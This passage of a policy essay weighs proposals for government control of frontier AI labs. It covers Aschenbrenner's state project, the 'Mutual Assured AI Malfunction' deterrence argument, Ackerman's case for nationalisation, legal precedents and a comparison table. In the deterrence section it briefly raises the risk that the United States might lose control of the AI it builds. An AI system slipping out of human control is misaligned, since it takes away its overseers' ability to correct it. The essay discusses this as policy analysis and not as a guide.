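In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a government AI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected that AI would soon do AI research and produce systems far more capable than people, with decisive military uses. He thought that no start-up could protect such systems from foreign spies, and that they should be controlled through a public chain of command. He thought the project might resemble the government's relationship with defence contractors, or a joint venture between laboratories and cloud companies,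 with the core researchers working in a secure facility.

The state would gain better security and direct influence over the models' purpose. But a joint venture would end the rivalry that Biden's economic officials credited with part of the American lead. Secrecy would stop outside researchers from examining the models, and classified government rules would replace the companies' published safety commitments. Clearance rules would also keep many of the laboratories' foreign staff out of the project.

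Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against an American Manhattan Project for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then led the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that the project's supporters wrongly assume rivals would let it succeed. If China believed that the project would give the United States lasting dominance, or that the United States might lose control of the resulting AI, China would have good reason to sabotage it. China could start with spying and cyberattacks on training runs and, in the extreme case, bomb the data centres.

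The three expect this threat to deter every major power from seeking dominance. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They would keep the United States competitive by other means, such as making more chips at home, and would keep chips and model weights away from terrorists.

The warning is convincing about a public race for dominance but less relevant to who owns the laboratories. China would have the same reason to sabotage a private company that was close to a decisive system. A state project may even be easier to bargain over, since a president can promise to halt it and let foreign inspectors in. The deterrent also depends on each side knowing how far the other has got, which is hard to judge when progress comes from better methods as well as visible data centres.

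### Outright nationalisation

*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), by the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman, goes furthest. Ackerman regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. He mocks Anthropic for proposing that regulators block a model only when it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, which he treats as permission to harm fewer. That reading is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a model does not excuse a company from liability for smaller harms. But he has a point that a private company helped choose the number.

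A president could not nationalise an AI laboratory without authority from Congress, and priority orders under the Defense Production Act fall well short of ownership. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no power to do so without Congress. Woodrow Wilson took over the railways in December 1917 under authority Congress had granted the year before. The government paid the owners and returned the lines in 1920.

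The Constitution would also require the government to compensate the laboratories' owners. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, buying the whole company would cost about 20 times the value of the 5% stake that Altman offered, and the government would still not own Anthropic or Google's AI business. Researchers could still resign, and some would move abroad.

Nationalisation would remove the profit motive, which pushes companies to release models early. Domestic competition would end if the government merged the laboratories, and officials would decide how much research to publish. The government would be both the developer and the military customer, so there would be no separate company to refuse the Department of War's terms, as Anthropic did. Ackerman's worry about concentrated power applies to a president who controls every frontier model at least as much as to five competing executives.

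### How much follows from NSM-25

The table compares the White House's reasoning in 2024 with what else a supporter of each proposal has to believe.

| Proposal | What NSM-25 already supplies | What a supporter must add |
|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantees | The industry's lead deserves public help | Private lenders will not finance enough data centres |
| A stake of 1% to 5% | Almost nothing | The public should share the profits |
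| Sanders's half share | Almost nothing | Private owners will make choices that harm the public |
| Power to block training | Frontier models carry serious risks, and their secrets need protection | Voluntary testing is not enough |
| State-led programme | Losing the lead would greatly harm security | There is a race to a decisive system, and the state can win it more safely |
| Nationalisation | AI matters to national security | Private control is itself dangerous, and state control is less so |

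Loan guarantees are the only proposal that one more factual claim would justify, but that claim was doubtful in 2025, when private investment was growing fast. The shareholding plans rest mostly on ideas about fairness and democracy that people could hold even if AI had no military use.

Supporters of a state-led programme start from the same fear of losing to a rival that motivated NSM-25, but merging the laboratories would give up the competition that Biden's officials valued.

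Nationalisation is one response to the belief that private control is dangerous. Amodei's veto would respond to much the same worry while leaving several companies free to compete and to refuse a government contract.
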